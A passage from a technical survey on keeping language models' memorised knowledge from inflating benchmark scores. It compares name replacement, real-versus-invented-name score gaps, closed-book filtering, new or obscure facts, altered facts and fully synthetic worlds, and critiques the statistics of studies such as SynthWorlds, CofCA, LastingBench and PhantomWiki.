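|---|---|---|
| Film-2 is about stealing secrets from dreams | No | Delete it or write "a science-fiction film" |
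| Film-2 came out in 2010 | No | Shift all the years or drop the column |
| Person-4 was born in 1970 | No | Shift it with the other years |
| Person-4 directed Film-2 | Yes | Keep it |
| Person-4 was born in City-3 | Yes | Keep it |

Other questions depend on the details that identify the subject, so those details can't be deleted. If the question asks for the birthplace of "the director of the film about stealing secrets from dreams", the plot is the evidence for the first hop. The builder then has to drop the item or report it separately as one that models can recognise. Dropping every recognisable item would leave a benchmark about obscure subjects. Deleting details that the question doesn't need also makes an item easier, because the context becomes shorter and has fewer distracting facts.

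The right size for a date shift depends on the dates. Wang and colleagues moved each event in SocietyBench by up to 180 days, which prevents a model from recalling the exact dates. The same shift would change a film's release year by at most one. Even shifting all the dates by ten years would preserve the fact that the director turned 40 in the year the film came out.

The study of conference calls suggests that a method can hide identities better without losing more information. The plain method replaced names, dates and numbers, about 19% of the text, yet GPT-4o-mini still identified two-thirds of the companies. Some names may have been missed, but descriptions of products and business lines also remained. The second method masked the text and then asked another model to identify the company and date. If the model succeeded, the method paraphrased the revealing passages and tested again,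 for up to three rounds.

In Wu and colleagues' credit-rating test, when the model read the original text, a rise of one standard deviation in its risk estimate went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. The figure was 4.7 points after plain replacement and 4.9 after the repeated paraphrasing. The paraphrasing hid the companies far better than plain replacement and lost no more of the signal. An abstract for a talk by the finance researcher William Mullins, published by the Universidad de Chile, reports that a similar procedure reduced identification to chance in more than 500,000 news articles.

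A multi-hop question depends on one particular sentence, unlike the task of predicting downgrades. A paraphrase that turns "Person-4 directed Film-2" into "Person-4 worked on Film-2" would make the question unanswerable from its context. After each round, the builder has to check again that the context supports the answer.

Invented names may prompt fewer guesses than placeholder codes. With the same prompt, the model in *SurrogateShield* recovered 1.53% of the details behind placeholders and none behind realistic substitutes. The researchers suggest this is because a placeholder shows where something is missing. But the trial had only 100 queries, and a model that doesn't notice a replacement might not try to guess the original name, even if it could still recognise the film from the plot.

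### Keeping the new names out of training data

Replacing names with codes no longer hides who is meant once a model has learned which name each code stands for. The restoration answers in AnonyRAG pair the codes with the real names, and the dataset is public. PERSON#200 stands for Queequeg throughout, so a model trained on these answers could translate the code without any clues.

Keeping the key private is not enough if the anonymised items stay the same for years. Later training data may include them, and a model can then learn that the director of Film-2 was born in City-3, just as it learned that Nolan was born in London. The closed-book rerun is good at detecting this. If a new model gives the right codes without the context more often than expected by chance, it was probably trained on the release.

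Drawing new names for each release makes any codes memorised from an earlier release wrong. Zhu and colleagues reshuffle the stock codes for every run, but keep them fixed within a run so that the model can follow each stock. A benchmark builder can publish the program that draws the names and keep each release's key private. Testing at least one model on two releases makes their scores easier to compare.

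Replacing names leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so a model that memorised an old release may still recognise a passage by its plot or dates. Answers such as "yes" or "1970" also stay the same in every release. Those items need new questions or source material once models have learned them.

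## Comparing scores with real and replaced names

Once a benchmark has a named and an anonymised version, a tester can run the same model on both and subtract one score from the other:

```
gap = score with real names − score with replaced names
```

Gu and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores with real and replaced names the knowledge advantage gap. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly with real names and 73% with replaced names, the gap is 7 points. The gap estimates how much the model gains, on balance, from knowing the real entities. Memory can also lead a model to a wrong answer, so a gap of zero may hide gains on some questions and equal losses on others.

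The gap between the two scores measures memory only if everything else stays the same. Both versions need the same facts, questions, distractors and document order. The tester must use the same model version, prompt, temperature and scoring rule for both, and accept equivalent forms of each answer. If a search program chooses the documents, it should choose the same ones for both versions. Otherwise, it might find the passage on Christopher Nolan but miss the otherwise identical passage on Tarvin Oskell, and that failure would add to the gap.

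Even carefully matched versions can differ in ways that change the gap.

| What else can differ | Usual effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| The new names are unfamiliar or hard to tell apart | Widens it |
| The replacement damaged some items | Usually widens it |
| The model recognises entities despite their new names | Narrows it |
| Real names make likely answers easier to guess | Widens it |
| Real names bring to mind facts that contradict the documents | Narrows it or makes it negative |
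| A search program finds fewer documents under the new names | Widens it |
| Real answers have more variants, such as "USA" and "United States" | Narrows it if the reference list omits some |

### How the gap depends on the documents

SynthWorlds comes close to an ideal comparison because Gu and colleagues generated the versions with real and replaced names from the same Wikidata facts. They wrote 1,200 pairs of questions, each combining two to four facts from different pages. In one pair, the real version asks who Ryan Reynolds's city of birth is named after (George Vancouver), and the renamed version asks the same about Derek Veylan's (Altheon Metronis). They also shifted the dates, so the gap in scores reflects the loss of both real names and real dates. The paper gives the number of documents in each version as both 6,920 and 6,290. The smaller number is more likely to be right, since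 it appears in both the table of statistics and the text describing it.

Four of the study's six models answered the questions, in four settings. In one, they had no documents. In another, they had ten documents, including every one the question required. In the other two, a search program chose the documents, either once at the start or repeatedly as the model reasoned. The table gives F1 with real names, F1 with invented names and, in brackets, the gap between them. Because of rounding, one gap differs by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown.

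| Model | No documents | All needed documents | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 (21.4) | 88.1 / 90.1 (−2.0) | 49.8 / 24.4 (25.4) | 54.3 / 38.1 (16.2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 (18.8) | 75.4 / 80.3 (−4.9) | 37.3 / 17.2 (20.1) | 46.8 / 38.3 (8.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 (15.5) | 66.4 / 76.7 (−10.3) | 41.0 / 20.2 (20.8) | 30.7 / 18.4 (12.3) |
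| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 (19.8) | 73.6 / 82.8 (−9.2) | 43.5 / 22.1 (21.5) | 38.3 / 23.6 (14.7) |

Without documents, the models scored about 20 with real names and almost nothing with invented ones, so nearly all of the real-name score came from memory or from guesses that the real names made possible. Scores from memory fell as the questions became more complex, so a benchmark with easier questions would show a wider gap between the two.

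When the models had all the documents they needed, the advantage of real names disappeared. GPT-5-mini did about equally well with both, and the other three did better with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory distracts models from the text when the names are familiar.

Part of the ten-point difference for gpt-oss-20b could also come from errors in converting the invented documents to real names, or from real answers having more variants that F1 can penalise. In any case, none of the four models gained overall from knowing the real entities when the context was complete.

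The gap between scores with real and replaced names was wider with a single search than with no documents, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and by 1.3 to 5.3 points for the other three models. The study gives 95% intervals for the scores but not for the gaps. If the four scores used to calculate GPT-5-mini's increase were independent, the increase would have a margin of about ±4.2 points, so it could be due to chance. The gap widened for all four models, but this is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be, because the models answered the same questions with nearly the same search results.

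The gap was smaller with repeated searches than with no documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By the same calculation, both changes have margins of about ±4.3 points, so the narrowing is clear for Gemini and less certain for GPT-5-mini.

The gap can narrow without a system getting better at using documents. When gpt-oss-20b went from one search to repeated searches, its gap shrank from 20.8 to 12.3 points because its score fell by 10.3 points with real names and only 1.8 with invented ones. Gu and colleagues explain that the gpt-oss models struggled with the prompt format for repeated searches. Testers should therefore publish both scores along with the gap.

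### The search program's part in the gap

The search program itself worked better with real names. Gu and colleagues used HippoRAG 2, with the language model GPT-5-mini building the document index. On average, a single search placed about 56% of the needed documents in its first five results with real names and about 45% with invented names. The indexing model may have used its own memory to connect real entities, or it may have handled unfamiliar names less well.

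With repeated searches, this difference shrank from 11 points to 6.7 for GPT-5-mini and 3.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues conclude that search quality is a main cause of the gaps. But Gemini still scored 8.5 points higher with real names when the searches were almost equally successful. It probably filled in some of the missing facts from memory, although search success could still differ on individual questions when the averages are similar.

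A tester could separate the two effects because every document in SynthWorlds has a counterpart in the other version. The search program would run once, on the real-name version. The model would then answer the questions once with the retrieved documents and once with their invented counterparts, so the same evidence would be missing both times. Any remaining gap in scores would come from the model. None of the study's four settings does this for incomplete search results.

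### Memory of pages the model hasn't seen

Gu and colleagues also tested all six models on a navigation task, in which a model has up to 30 steps to get from one page to another by clicking links. The shortest route usually takes about five. In one setting, the model saw only the links on each page, and in the other it also saw the text. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 tasks completed with real and with invented names, with the gap in brackets.

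| Model | Links only | Links and text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 / 19.8 (31.0) | 52.3 / 30.6 (21.7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 / 15.6 (20.5) | 41.5 / 28.0 (13.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 / 13.2 (15.4) | 31.5 / 22.4 (9.1) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 / 16.2 (23.7) | 45.6 / 30.3 (15.3) |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 45.3 / 17.4 (27.9) | 49.4 / 31.6 (17.8) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 43.6 / 16.2 (27.4) | 45.4 / 28.5 (16.9) |

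Showing models the current page's text narrowed the gap for every model but didn't close it. Memory often provides information about unvisited pages that the current page doesn't contain. One model looking for the page on the Brussels metropolitan area inferred that Ghent's page probably links to Belgian geography because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium.

To measure how often this happened, Gu and colleagues counted the steps in which a model's written reasoning named an entity it hadn't yet seen. With links only, GPT-5-mini did this in 48% of steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. With text, the figures fell to 35% and 15%. With invented names, there were no such steps.

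The counts confirm that the models drew on memory, but they don't measure how much it helped. Adding the text cut Gemini's outside references by three-quarters and GPT-5-mini's by about a quarter, yet the gap narrowed by 7.0 points for Gemini and 9.3 for GPT-5-mini. A model may mention a remembered fact that doesn't affect its choice.

### When remembered facts don't give the answer

Replacing names has little effect if the remembered answer would have been wrong. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models lists of 200 facts about present and former countries, such as South Korea having diplomatic relations with Ukraine. The five tasks included checking whether a fact was in the list, counting a country's relations, finding the entity with the most connections, and finding the shortest chain between two entities. Across all tasks and five formats for the facts,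 the models averaged 38.5% with real names and 38.3% with pseudonyms.

The researchers attribute this to each list containing only a sample of the real facts. If a list includes only three of the countries that border France, the correct count is three, and a model that answers from memory with France's real number of neighbours will be wrong.

Memorised information was unlikely to help with most of the questions Markowitz and colleagues used, so their conclusion that language models don't rely heavily on it when working with such lists is too broad. Unlike those questions, the Inception question can be answered correctly from memory.

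The small average change also combines larger changes in opposite directions. With pseudonyms, the average score for finding the most connected entity rose from 12.4% to 15.5%, while the score for finding the shortest chain fell from 7.5% to 5.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 3.0 points overall, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 2.6. Each task had only 100 questions, repeated in five formats, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

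However, memory could explain the results on both tasks. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that familiar names led models to guess well-connected countries instead of counting. In the shortest-chain task, the researchers looked for all the shortest chains in the full database, made sure that one of them was in the model's list, and accepted any of them as correct. A model given real names could therefore get credit for remembering a chain that wasn't in its list.

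The gap can also be small when models don't remember the answers. In SocietyBench, a model reads a timeline of a real event up to a certain date and estimates the probability of later developments. Its calibration score is 100 minus the weighted average error in percentage points, so a model that always answers 50% scores 50. The six models averaged about 67 on the anonymised timelines, and only 1.0 point more when Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates.

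They conclude that the models' judgements don't depend on memorised identities. The scores support this, because a model that remembered how an event turned out could answer close to 0% or 100% and score near 100, far above the average of about 68 with real names. But the study reports the 1.0 points only as an average, so losses elsewhere could hide a larger gain for one model or event. Some of the events may also have been too recent for every model to have learned their outcomes.

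Wang and colleagues also scored the models' predicted dates against the real dates, and the scores fell sharply. The models were therefore not simply repeating the real dates. This check can't rule out that the models remembered the time between events, which the date shift leaves unchanged. A model that recognised a court case could recall that the ruling came three weeks after the hearing and add three weeks to the shifted hearing date.

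### Comparisons that changed more than the names

An early comparison, *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger drop, but it used different questions for the two scores. The researchers, who are not the team that anonymised conference calls, had a language model replace names and other important words in 300 Wikipedia passages. They changed the wording further by translating the text into Chinese and back. They then used a model to write a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage. People checked the passages and questions.

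GPT-4 scored 69.9 EM on 300 questions from HotpotQA and 53.1 on the new two-hop questions. Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to contamination, but the new questions may have been harder. They concern different subjects and come from a language model instead of crowd workers. The size of the drop also depends on which benchmark is used for comparison. It is 16.8 points from HotpotQA, 6.6 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where GPT-4 scored 59.7, and 4.2 from MuSiQue, where it scored 57.3.

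The researchers also ran a closer comparison on another 300 HotpotQA passages, using only two-hop questions. They tested the models on the original material, on a version with words replaced, and on a version with words replaced and the text paraphrased. The table gives the exact match (EM) scores.

| Model | Original | After replacement | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.35 | 71.55 | 68.18 |
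| GPT-4 | 71.35 | 65.62 | 63.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.58 | 60.74 | 57.94 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.28 | 57.94 | 55.46 |
| Bing Chat | 61.72 | 53.78 | 51.97 |
| text-davinci-003 | 56.67 | 52.43 | 49.65 |

GPT-4 lost 7.9 points in total, less than half of the 16.8-point drop in the comparison with HotpotQA. Replacing names accounted for 5.7 points and paraphrasing for 2.1. The real names had already been replaced before paraphrasing, so the 2.1-point loss is unlikely to come from GPT-4 no longer recognizing them. The paraphrasing may have made some questions harder or unanswerable.

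Even the 5.7 points reflect more than memory. In one example, replacement turned the film and television director Elliott Lester into Marvin Kellaway, a "movie and radio helmsman" who "commenced his helming genesis" in 2007 instead of making his directing debut in 2006. This changed facts and ordinary words as well as names, and made the text harder to read. Wu and colleagues also seem to have written new questions for the rewritten passages, so the two sets of questions may not have matched exactly.

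They then asked the models the sub-questions for the new two-hop set, as described in the earlier section on separate hops. The table gives percentages of all questions, scored by EM.

| Model | Right, with both sub-answers right | Right, with at least one sub-answer wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 45.2 | 8.9 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4 | 36.3 | 8.0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 69.0 |

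When GPT-3.5 answered the full question correctly, it got a sub-question wrong more than half the time, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that models often skip the intended reasoning. But strict scoring could explain some of these cases, because under exact match (EM), "4 August 2002" is wrong when the reference answer is "2002". Memory is an unlikely explanation, since the passages describe invented facts. The table doesn't include equivalent results for real names, so it can't show whether models skip more steps when they know the subject.

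*LV-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for long texts, changed the names and other key phrases in six of its datasets, including one based on HotpotQA, to prevent models from answering from memory or common sense. Annotators chose the words to replace and wrote a substitute for each. They made the changes throughout the context, then revised the substitutes until no contradictions remained.

The benchmark also inserts confusing sentences that resemble the question and its answer. *EpMAN* (2025), which presents a method for handling long texts, tests models on the versions with both replaced names and confusing sentences. Scores on these versions alone can't show how much of any drop comes from models being unable to answer from memory and how much comes from the confusing sentences. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to run the original text, each change separately, and both together.

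### Higher scores after replacement

Replacing names can also raise a score when the test measures whether a model uses the supplied facts. Sheikhi and colleagues gave models a conversation and a relevant fact, such as who starred in a film, and asked for the next reply. Another model then searched the reply for the fact's missing part, and F1 measured how well what it found matched that part. This score, which the researchers call attachment, doesn't measure whether the rest of the reply is true.

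Attachment rose for all seven models when codes replaced the names. The increase ranged from 0.33 points for a small DeepSeek model to 5.99 for QwQ, an open reasoning model. In one example, a model assumed that Julia Roberts was married to Tom Hanks when it saw their real names, but kept to the supplied fact when it saw codes.

The scoring may have produced part of the increase. "Robert Downey Jr." has several shorter forms that would lose points, while "P1" can be written only one way. A tester could estimate this effect by replacing the real names in the replies with codes and scoring the replies again.

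Telling the largest DeepSeek model more explicitly to use only the supplied facts had a similar effect, raising its attachment score from 85.6 to 87.7 with real names. Replacing the names with codes under the same instructions raised it further, to 90.7. The gap between real names and codes therefore depends on the prompt, and a comparison that uses only one prompt may not apply to others.

Sheikhi and colleagues also tested a dataset in which half of the conversations had codes and half had real names. For the two larger DeepSeek models, the attachment score fell between those for the two full datasets. They take this as a sign that codes cause the increase and that a less thorough anonymiser would still help. But a mixture of two sets of conversations should score between them in any case. To test a weaker anonymiser, they would have had to leave some names unchanged within each conversation.

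The codes made most models' replies slightly less natural, by up to 3.5 points on an automatic measure. Coherence fell by less than one point for every model except QwQ, which improved on both measures.

### Why the gaps differ

The results seem to conflict partly because memory could help more in some tests than in others. In SynthWorlds, real names helped most when the model had no documents or only some of those it needed. When it had all of them, the answer could be found in the text, so memory could only interfere. In KG-LLM-Bench, most remembered answers were wrong for the sample of facts supplied. In SocietyBench, models seem to have remembered little about what happened next. Scores dropped more in CofCA partly because it also used new questions and rewritten text.

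A benchmark builder therefore can't take the score gap from one study and apply it to another benchmark. A small gap on the Inception question when the model is given the full table and all four passages wouldn't show that the model can't answer the question from memory. If the same model had to search for the passages, it might fail to find the one on Nolan and still answer "London" from memory.

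A small gap also doesn't prove that the original questions require reading. If a model can answer "London" from memory but can find the replacement name, "City-3", just as easily by reading, the gap on that item is zero. Judging a benchmark therefore requires closed-book scores and tests with missing evidence as well.

### Controls for a sound comparison

One set of new names may be unusually easy or hard, so a tester should draw several sets at random and run every model on all of them. Suppose a model scores 80% with real names and 71%, 75%, 70%, 74% and 75% with five sets of new names. The average with new names is 73%, so the gap is 7 points, but testing with only one of these sets could have given a gap anywhere from 5 to 10 points. Gu and colleagues note that their method can easily produce new sets, though their published scores use only one.

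More sets of invented names don't remove the effect of unfamiliarity, because all of them are unfamiliar. To measure it, the tester can add a version with equally famous real names, much as Yan and colleagues compared several kinds of replacement. The number of views of each Wikipedia page is a convenient way to match the names' fame. Suppose this version scores 75%:

```
real − equally famous = 80 − 75 = 5   mostly lost memory of the right facts
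equally famous − invented = 75 − 73 = 2   mostly unfamiliar names
```

The division is only approximate because the model may also remember facts about famous replacements, such as Akira Kurosawa's connection to Tokyo. The tester should count wrong answers that match these memories. If they are 1% of all items, and the model would otherwise have answered them correctly, the score with famous replacements would have been 76%. Lost memory would then account for 4 points and unfamiliar names for 3.

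Items about obscure subjects provide another check. A model that can't answer any of an item's sub-questions without documents probably has little relevant memory to use, so a drop in score on these items after replacement suggests that the new names or the editing made them harder. The drop may understate the added difficulty for famous subjects, since an obscure real name is already almost as unfamiliar as an invented one.

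The statistics should compare the two versions of each item, because the totals hide how many answers changed. Suppose a model answers 1,000 items with these results:

| | Right with new names | Wrong with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Right with real names | 700 | 100 |
| Wrong with real names | 30 | 170 |

Let b be the 100 items it got right only with real names, c the 30 it got right only with new names, and n the total number of items. The gap and its standard error are

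```
gap = (b − c) / n = (100 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.07
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.011
```

The 95% margin on the difference between the two scores is about ±2.2 points. It would be about ±3.7 if the scores were treated as coming from unrelated sets of items. Pairing narrows the margin here because the 870 items with the same outcome in both versions add no noise to the difference.

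The paired table also shows changes that cancel out. If b and c were both 100, the gap would be zero even though 200 answers had changed. Some of those changes could be random, so the tester should run the real-name version twice and count the answers that change between runs. If about 200 change, the new names may have made no difference. If only 20 change, the names probably affected many items in both directions, and reading those items may show whether memory, damage or scoring was responsible.

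F1 gives partial credit rather than marking each answer right or wrong, so the tester can instead subtract the two F1 scores for each item and use a bootstrap to estimate the margin of error for the average gap. The tester draws items at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then calculates its average gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives the 95% confidence interval. Each draw should keep an item's real version together with all its renamed versions.

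Questions that share facts should also be drawn together. SynthWorlds can use the same fact or bridge entity in up to five questions of each type. If a model remembers that fact, it may score higher on all of them, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. Drawing whole groups of related questions accounts for this and usually gives a wider margin of error.

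## Other ways to keep memory out, and when to use each

Besides replacing names, a benchmark builder can keep models from answering from memory by dropping questions they answer correctly without the documents, asking about facts they are unlikely to have learned, changing the facts in the documents, or inventing a world and writing documents about it. These methods differ in how much work they take and how long they stay effective as new models are released.

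### Dropping questions that models can already answer

Using the closed-book test as a filter takes the least work. Arya (2026) did this in *RECON* with 1,604 questions about 24 long case files on crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried every question without the case file. Arya dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly and used the other 1,414 for the main results. The filter took about 4,800 short prompts.

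RECON's cases are invented, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers. The filter must have caught lucky guesses and questions whose wording gave the answer away. About a quarter of the questions offer six options with one right answer. If all three models guessed at random on these, at least two would be right 7.4% of the time:

```
3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ ≈ 0.074
```

Arya told the models to abstain unless they were confident, which should have reduced guessing. On a benchmark made from Wikipedia, the same filter would also catch answers the models actually remembered, so it would probably remove more questions.

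The result depends on which models do the filtering. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a question stays in the benchmark if only the strongest model can answer it from memory. Suppose that model can answer 40% of the questions from memory and the other two can answer 20% each, independently of one another. The filter then drops about 17% of the questions, and the strongest model can still answer 31% of the rest from memory. Real models tend to memorize the same famous facts, so the filter would work somewhat better than this. Dropping every question that any of the three answers would be stricter, but would also discard more questions because of a single lucky guess.

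A filter can also distort the ranking of models. The benchmark also tests all three of Arya's filter models, and each loses questions it had already answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not a filter model, has the highest accuracy of any model reading the full case files, at 22.4%, compared with 20.3% for GPT-5.1. Scores on all 1,604 questions would show whether the filter contributed to that difference.

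Filtering also shifts a benchmark towards obscure subjects. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are about famous subjects, and the filter models can answer 60% of those from memory but only 10% of the others. Filtering leaves 200 questions about famous subjects and 450 about obscure ones, so the famous share falls from 50% to 31%. Any drop in scores then comes partly from the change in subjects and partly from removing questions that models could answer from memory.

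The builder has to rerun the filter whenever a stronger model appears, and each run shrinks the benchmark. If the builder has published each model's result on every question, anyone can recompute older models' scores on the questions that remain. Even when rerun, the filter misses questions for which a model remembers only one hop.

### Asking about new facts

A model can't remember a fact that first appeared after its training data ends. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this idea to build HybridRAG-Bench. They collect scientific preprints from a chosen period, and a language model extracts a network of facts from them. A program picks a chain of linked facts, and a language model writes a question from the chain and its supporting text. A check then removes questions that can't be answered from the material or that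 refer to "this paper". The three published sets, on artificial intelligence, governance and bioinformatics, contain 2,869 questions. People checked 300 of them and judged 92% of the reference answers correct.

Seven models answered between 20% and 44% of Lin and colleagues' questions correctly when asked directly without documents. Lin and colleagues assume that models can't recover the answers from memory alone, because the preprints are newer than the models' training data. Many of the correct answers came from what-if questions, which ask how a result would change if, for example, a study had used another method. In the governance set, Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning in writing without documents, answered 92% of the what-if questions correctly. These questions make up 18% of the set but accounted for 42% of the model's correct answers. Excluding them lowers its accuracy without documents from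 39% to 27%.

The remaining 27% may come partly from old facts in new documents. A preprint from this year can describe a method that researchers have used for a decade, so a model may be able to answer a question about it from memory. The grader, a language model, may also have accepted plausible general replies. Questions from recent documents therefore still need a closed-book test.

New facts also stop keeping memory out once a later training run includes them. Lin and colleagues show this by asking three Qwen models two sets of questions from March 2024, about films and sports, without giving them documents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

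| Model | Training data ends | Films, all | Sports, all | Films, fast-changing facts | Sports, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3 | 23.8 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mid-2024 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 22.3 | 27.4 |

Qwen3-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as the other two, so size doesn't explain its lead. Lin and colleagues add that general ability rose by only 6.7% between the first and last model. That percentage is based on a rating with an arbitrary zero point, so it can't show how much of the rise came from newer data. The fast-changing facts are better evidence. When asked for the latest film involving Denis Villeneuve, the two older models named *Dune* from 2021, while Qwen3 correctly named *Dune: Part Two*.

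A builder can repeat the procedure with newer documents, and HybridRAG-Bench is designed for this. Each time, the language model has to read every document, and the computation needed grows in proportion to the length of the text. Each edition also has different questions, so scores aren't directly comparable between editions.

### Asking about obscure facts

A model is less likely to learn an obscure fact, because few texts repeat it. FCMR's use of company filings follows this reasoning. *MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measures obscurity directly by counting how often each Wikidata fact occurs across Wikipedia. It joins popular and unpopular facts into chains of up to four hops, leaving out chains whose two ends have a direct link in the data. GPT-4o then wrote the questions. This part of the benchmark has 17,887 questions, and a second part has 10,479 about old and new facts.

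Without documents, GPT-4o answered 78% of the single-hop questions in the popularity part, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 50%. These figures cover popular and unpopular facts together, but they suggest that larger models know more of the material. Later models may therefore know facts that are too obscure for today's models.

On the single-hop questions in the second part, GPT-4o scored only 21%. He et al. counted a fact as new if it appeared in Wikidata in June 2024 but not in June 2021. This is an approximation, because volunteers also add old facts to Wikidata. The newest of these facts are now two and a half years old, so the training data of current models probably includes many of them.

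### Changing the facts

A builder can also make the remembered answer wrong. After running LastingBench's detection tests, Fang and colleagues altered the evidence for the items they had flagged:

```
1. A reasoning model answers a rephrased question and quotes its evidence.
2. A search uses the question, answer and reasoning to find the key passages.
3. The model answers again from those passages alone. If it fails, the search repeats.
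4. A language model proposes a false answer and rewrites the evidence to support it.
5. After several such rewrites, a program keeps the one with the highest score.
```

In the worked example, the rewritten passage might give Nolan's birthplace as Oslo. The reference answer then becomes "Oslo", and a model that answers "London" from memory gets no credit.

The score in the last step uses perplexity (PPL), which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a question q, it is

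```
score = PPL(q) − PPL(q | rewritten evidence)
```

The formula gives a higher score to a rewrite that makes the question less surprising, although Fang and colleagues say a higher score means a stronger contradiction of what the model knows. Suppose the question has a perplexity of 20 alone, 12 after one rewrite and 25 after another. The scores are 8 and −5, so the program keeps the first rewrite. A builder who wants the rewrite that raises perplexity most must reverse the subtraction. Even then, the measure is indirect because it covers the question and not the false answer. For example, "In which city was the director of Inception born?" may be about equally surprising after a passage that mentions Oslo and one that mentions Leeds.

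Most models scored lower after the changes, especially on HotpotQA. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler method on HotpotQA, in which a language model picked a random alternative answer and rewrote the evidence to match. The table gives EM under LastingBench's scoring for seven of the ten models in that comparison.

| Model | Original facts | Random false answer | Selected false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
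| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Fang and colleagues altered only 71% of the HotpotQA items. If GPT-4o's score on the rest stayed the same, its score on the altered items fell by about 0.34.

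Across all ten models, random rewriting lowered the score by an average of 0.15 and selected rewriting by 0.20, so about three-quarters of the drop from selected rewriting didn't depend on the selection. Both methods put false facts into the text, so comparing them can't separate the effect of contradicting memory from the effect of damaged items. A third version that rewrote the same sentences but kept the true answer would help measure the damage.

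On MuSiQue, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.51 to 0.39, but five of the eleven models improved, including Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 0.23 to 0.33. Losing remembered answers can't explain an improvement. The prompt told the language model to make the rewritten sentences sufficient to answer the question, so some evidence may have become easier to use.

Changed facts also test whether a model follows the documents when they contradict its memory. A model that completes both hops and finds Oslo in the passage still gets no credit if it rejects the passage as wrong and answers London from memory. A builder may want to measure this for some purposes, but it is a different ability from combining evidence. The prompt should at least include an instruction to treat the documents as true. The builder can also compare the results with those from a version that uses invented names, which requires the same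 reasoning but contradicts no known facts.

A changed fact can also clash with other documents. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025. The builder would also have to edit the article on Beethoven, which may mention that the two met in 1787. LastingBench rewrites only the passages that its search finds, so the original fact can remain elsewhere in a long context. Changing facts well therefore takes a lot of work, because someone has to check the whole context of each item.

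Fang and colleagues argue that altered items will also be harder to memorise. They trained four models on the original and altered versions of 2WikiMultiHopQA, and training loss (the error in predicting the training text) stayed higher on the altered version. This suggests slower learning, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn the false answers. A later model can memorise answers such as "Oslo" once the altered items are public.

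### Inventing the whole world

PhantomWiki uses no real facts. A program creates fictional people with family trees, friends, birth dates, jobs and hobbies, and turns each person's facts into a short article. It then builds questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" and uses a logic program to find every correct answer. The articles list only close relatives, so finding the nephew alone takes two steps.

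Generating such a world takes about a second on an ordinary processor for 100 people, and under six minutes for 100,000. The builder can therefore publish the program and create a new world for every evaluation, so answers memorised from an old world won't help. Gong and colleagues haven't tested whether this prevents memorisation from helping, but it follows from the design as long as the new world stays private until the test. Training on many such worlds could still teach a model the format.

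The method also makes it easy to control difficulty. The table gives F1 for worlds of different sizes when the models reason in writing. In the last column, the models search for articles themselves.

| Model | 50 people, all articles supplied | 500 people, all articles supplied | 5,000 people, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 41.0 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.4 | 26.0 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6 | 25.2 | 23.5 |

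Scores vary a little from one world to the next. For Llama-3.3-70B, the standard error over three worlds of 50 people was 1.75 points, so single worlds differed from their average by about three points. Anyone who generates a new world for each evaluation should average scores over several worlds.

The main objection to PhantomWiki is that its text is far more regular than real documents. Its articles consist of sentences like "The job of David is a farmer." A short program could turn them back into a database and answer every question without understanding ordinary prose. The questions are still hard for models because some require many steps, and scores were close to zero at about 15 steps. A model that answers them can follow long chains through uniform text, but it may not be able to find the same links in a newspaper article. Gong and colleagues tried having Llama-3.3-70B write the articles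 but went back to templates because the model introduced factual errors.

In *MDBench*, Peper, Qiu and colleagues (2025) accept that risk to get more natural text. They use GPT-4o to edit Wikipedia tables so that each answer depends on several rows. In one demonstration, Belgium leads Turkey by 600 film showings to 200 until an added row gives Turkey another 500. GPT-4o then turns every row into a document of about 270 tokens.

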